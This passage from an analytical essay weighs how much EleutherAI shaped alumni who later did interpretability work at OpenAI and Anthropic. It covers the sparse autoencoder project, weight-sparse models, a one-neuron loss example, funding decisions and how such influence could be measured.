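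The EleutherAI leader replied that the project had moved to the group's server in June and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. The server also had a channel for follow-up projects, and more than half a dozen people were working on them. The objector accepted that this was worth mentioning.

The author list supports EleutherAI on one point, since only Sharkey gave Apollo as an affiliation. But EleutherAI invites any volunteer on a project it organises to use its name, so an affiliation is weak evidence that the group trained the person. The idea came from Conjecture, and the project was already under way when it moved. The computing power was probably replaceable, because the training runs were short. EleutherAI most likely contributed a place to work, some feedback and models that suited the experiments. It deserves a share of the credit for these,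 but they are a much smaller contribution than teaching Cunningham to do the research.

### Where one person may have made a difference

Gao's work on weight-sparse models is more likely to have changed what a lab did. Anthropic had tried a related approach, training language models so that very few neurons were active at once, but had given it up by October 2023.

Anthropic explained the problem with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is

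$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model is always left with two possible words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though no features overlap. In Anthropic's experiments, neurons that usually fired alone still had several meanings.

Gao's team limited the connections between neurons instead, so this argument does not directly apply to their models. Gao had already begun exploring sparse circuits during the GPT-4 work. OpenAI might well not have pursued them under a different leader, but his interest in circuits has little visible connection to EleutherAI. Cunningham's SAE project has a documented connection to EleutherAI, but Anthropic would almost certainly have used SAEs without it. Neither case supports all three premises well.

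### Did the moves do good?

The argument in favour is that people who knew how to build large models turned to alignment. One commentator, who had interviewed Leahy at length, counted four of EleutherAI's five core members among them, including those who went to Conjecture. Leahy has said that several professors joined the group because they were interested in scaling and became convinced there that alignment mattered, but he was defending his own project and did not name them.

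The commentator also estimated EleutherAI's overall effect, using the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper as the unit. The estimates included 0.25 to 1 unit of good from the career changes and 0.1 to 0.4 units of harm from publishing the Pile, because leading labs could train on it too. There were eight such ranges, each meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the truth. Adding up their lower and upper ends gave a total between −1 and 3.3. If the errors are independent, that range is too wide, and it should be roughly 0.3 to 2. But the inputs are one person's guesses, so the narrower range deserves no more trust.

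Sceptics can point to the work EleutherAI did before its members joined the labs. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, rejected Leahy's application for funding for the group. One of the people involved later explained that EleutherAI's work had looked mostly like capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. If so, the labs were hiring people whose main experience was in the kind of research that worried alignment researchers, and some of them, such as Ben Wang, continued doing it.

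The fund had been interested in paying for alignment research by some of the same people, and it later supported one of Cunningham's co-authors on the SAE paper. Another funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research at EleutherAI and hire others to help. By then EleutherAI had shifted towards interpretability, so these decisions do not show that the earlier refusal was wrong. However, its earlier models and data proved useful for that research, as the experiments on Pythia and the Pile show.

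The departures that helped the labs also set back open research. EleutherAI wrote that losing these people left it poorly placed to do alignment research outside interpretability until the second half of 2022. A lab with money can usually replace an experienced researcher, but a volunteer group may have nobody to take over.

The loss was temporary. By early 2023 Curtis Huebner was EleutherAI's head of alignment, and The Decoder reported that its members had written 28 papers in the previous 18 months, a period that included the lull. Some of the departures also helped outsiders, since the volunteers built their SAE project on work from Conjecture.

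How much good the two safety hires did depends on whom the labs would have hired instead, which nobody outside the labs knows. It also depends on whether the methods work. If SAEs turn out to have limited use for safety, bringing SAE experience to Anthropic did less good than it seemed to at the time.

### Separating teaching from selection

The best test would compare people who were equally able before they had any contact with EleutherAI. If its summer programme has more good applicants than places, researchers could check whether people who narrowly got in later did different work from those who narrowly missed out. A lasting difference between two such similar groups would be good evidence that the programme had changed people.

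Only two EleutherAI alumni are known to have joined a lab's safety or interpretability team, too few for a useful statistical comparison with similar colleagues. If 50 percent of alumni and 30 percent of similar colleagues went on to lead an interpretability project, a study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

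Records of individual projects would be more useful. EleutherAI's public channels and code histories could show which skills Gao had when the group started and which he learned from other members. Anthropic's internal notes could show whether Bricken was arguing for SAEs before he read Conjecture's report. For the third premise, the most useful documents would be the proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic considered before the alumni arrived, which would show what the teams were planning to do without them.
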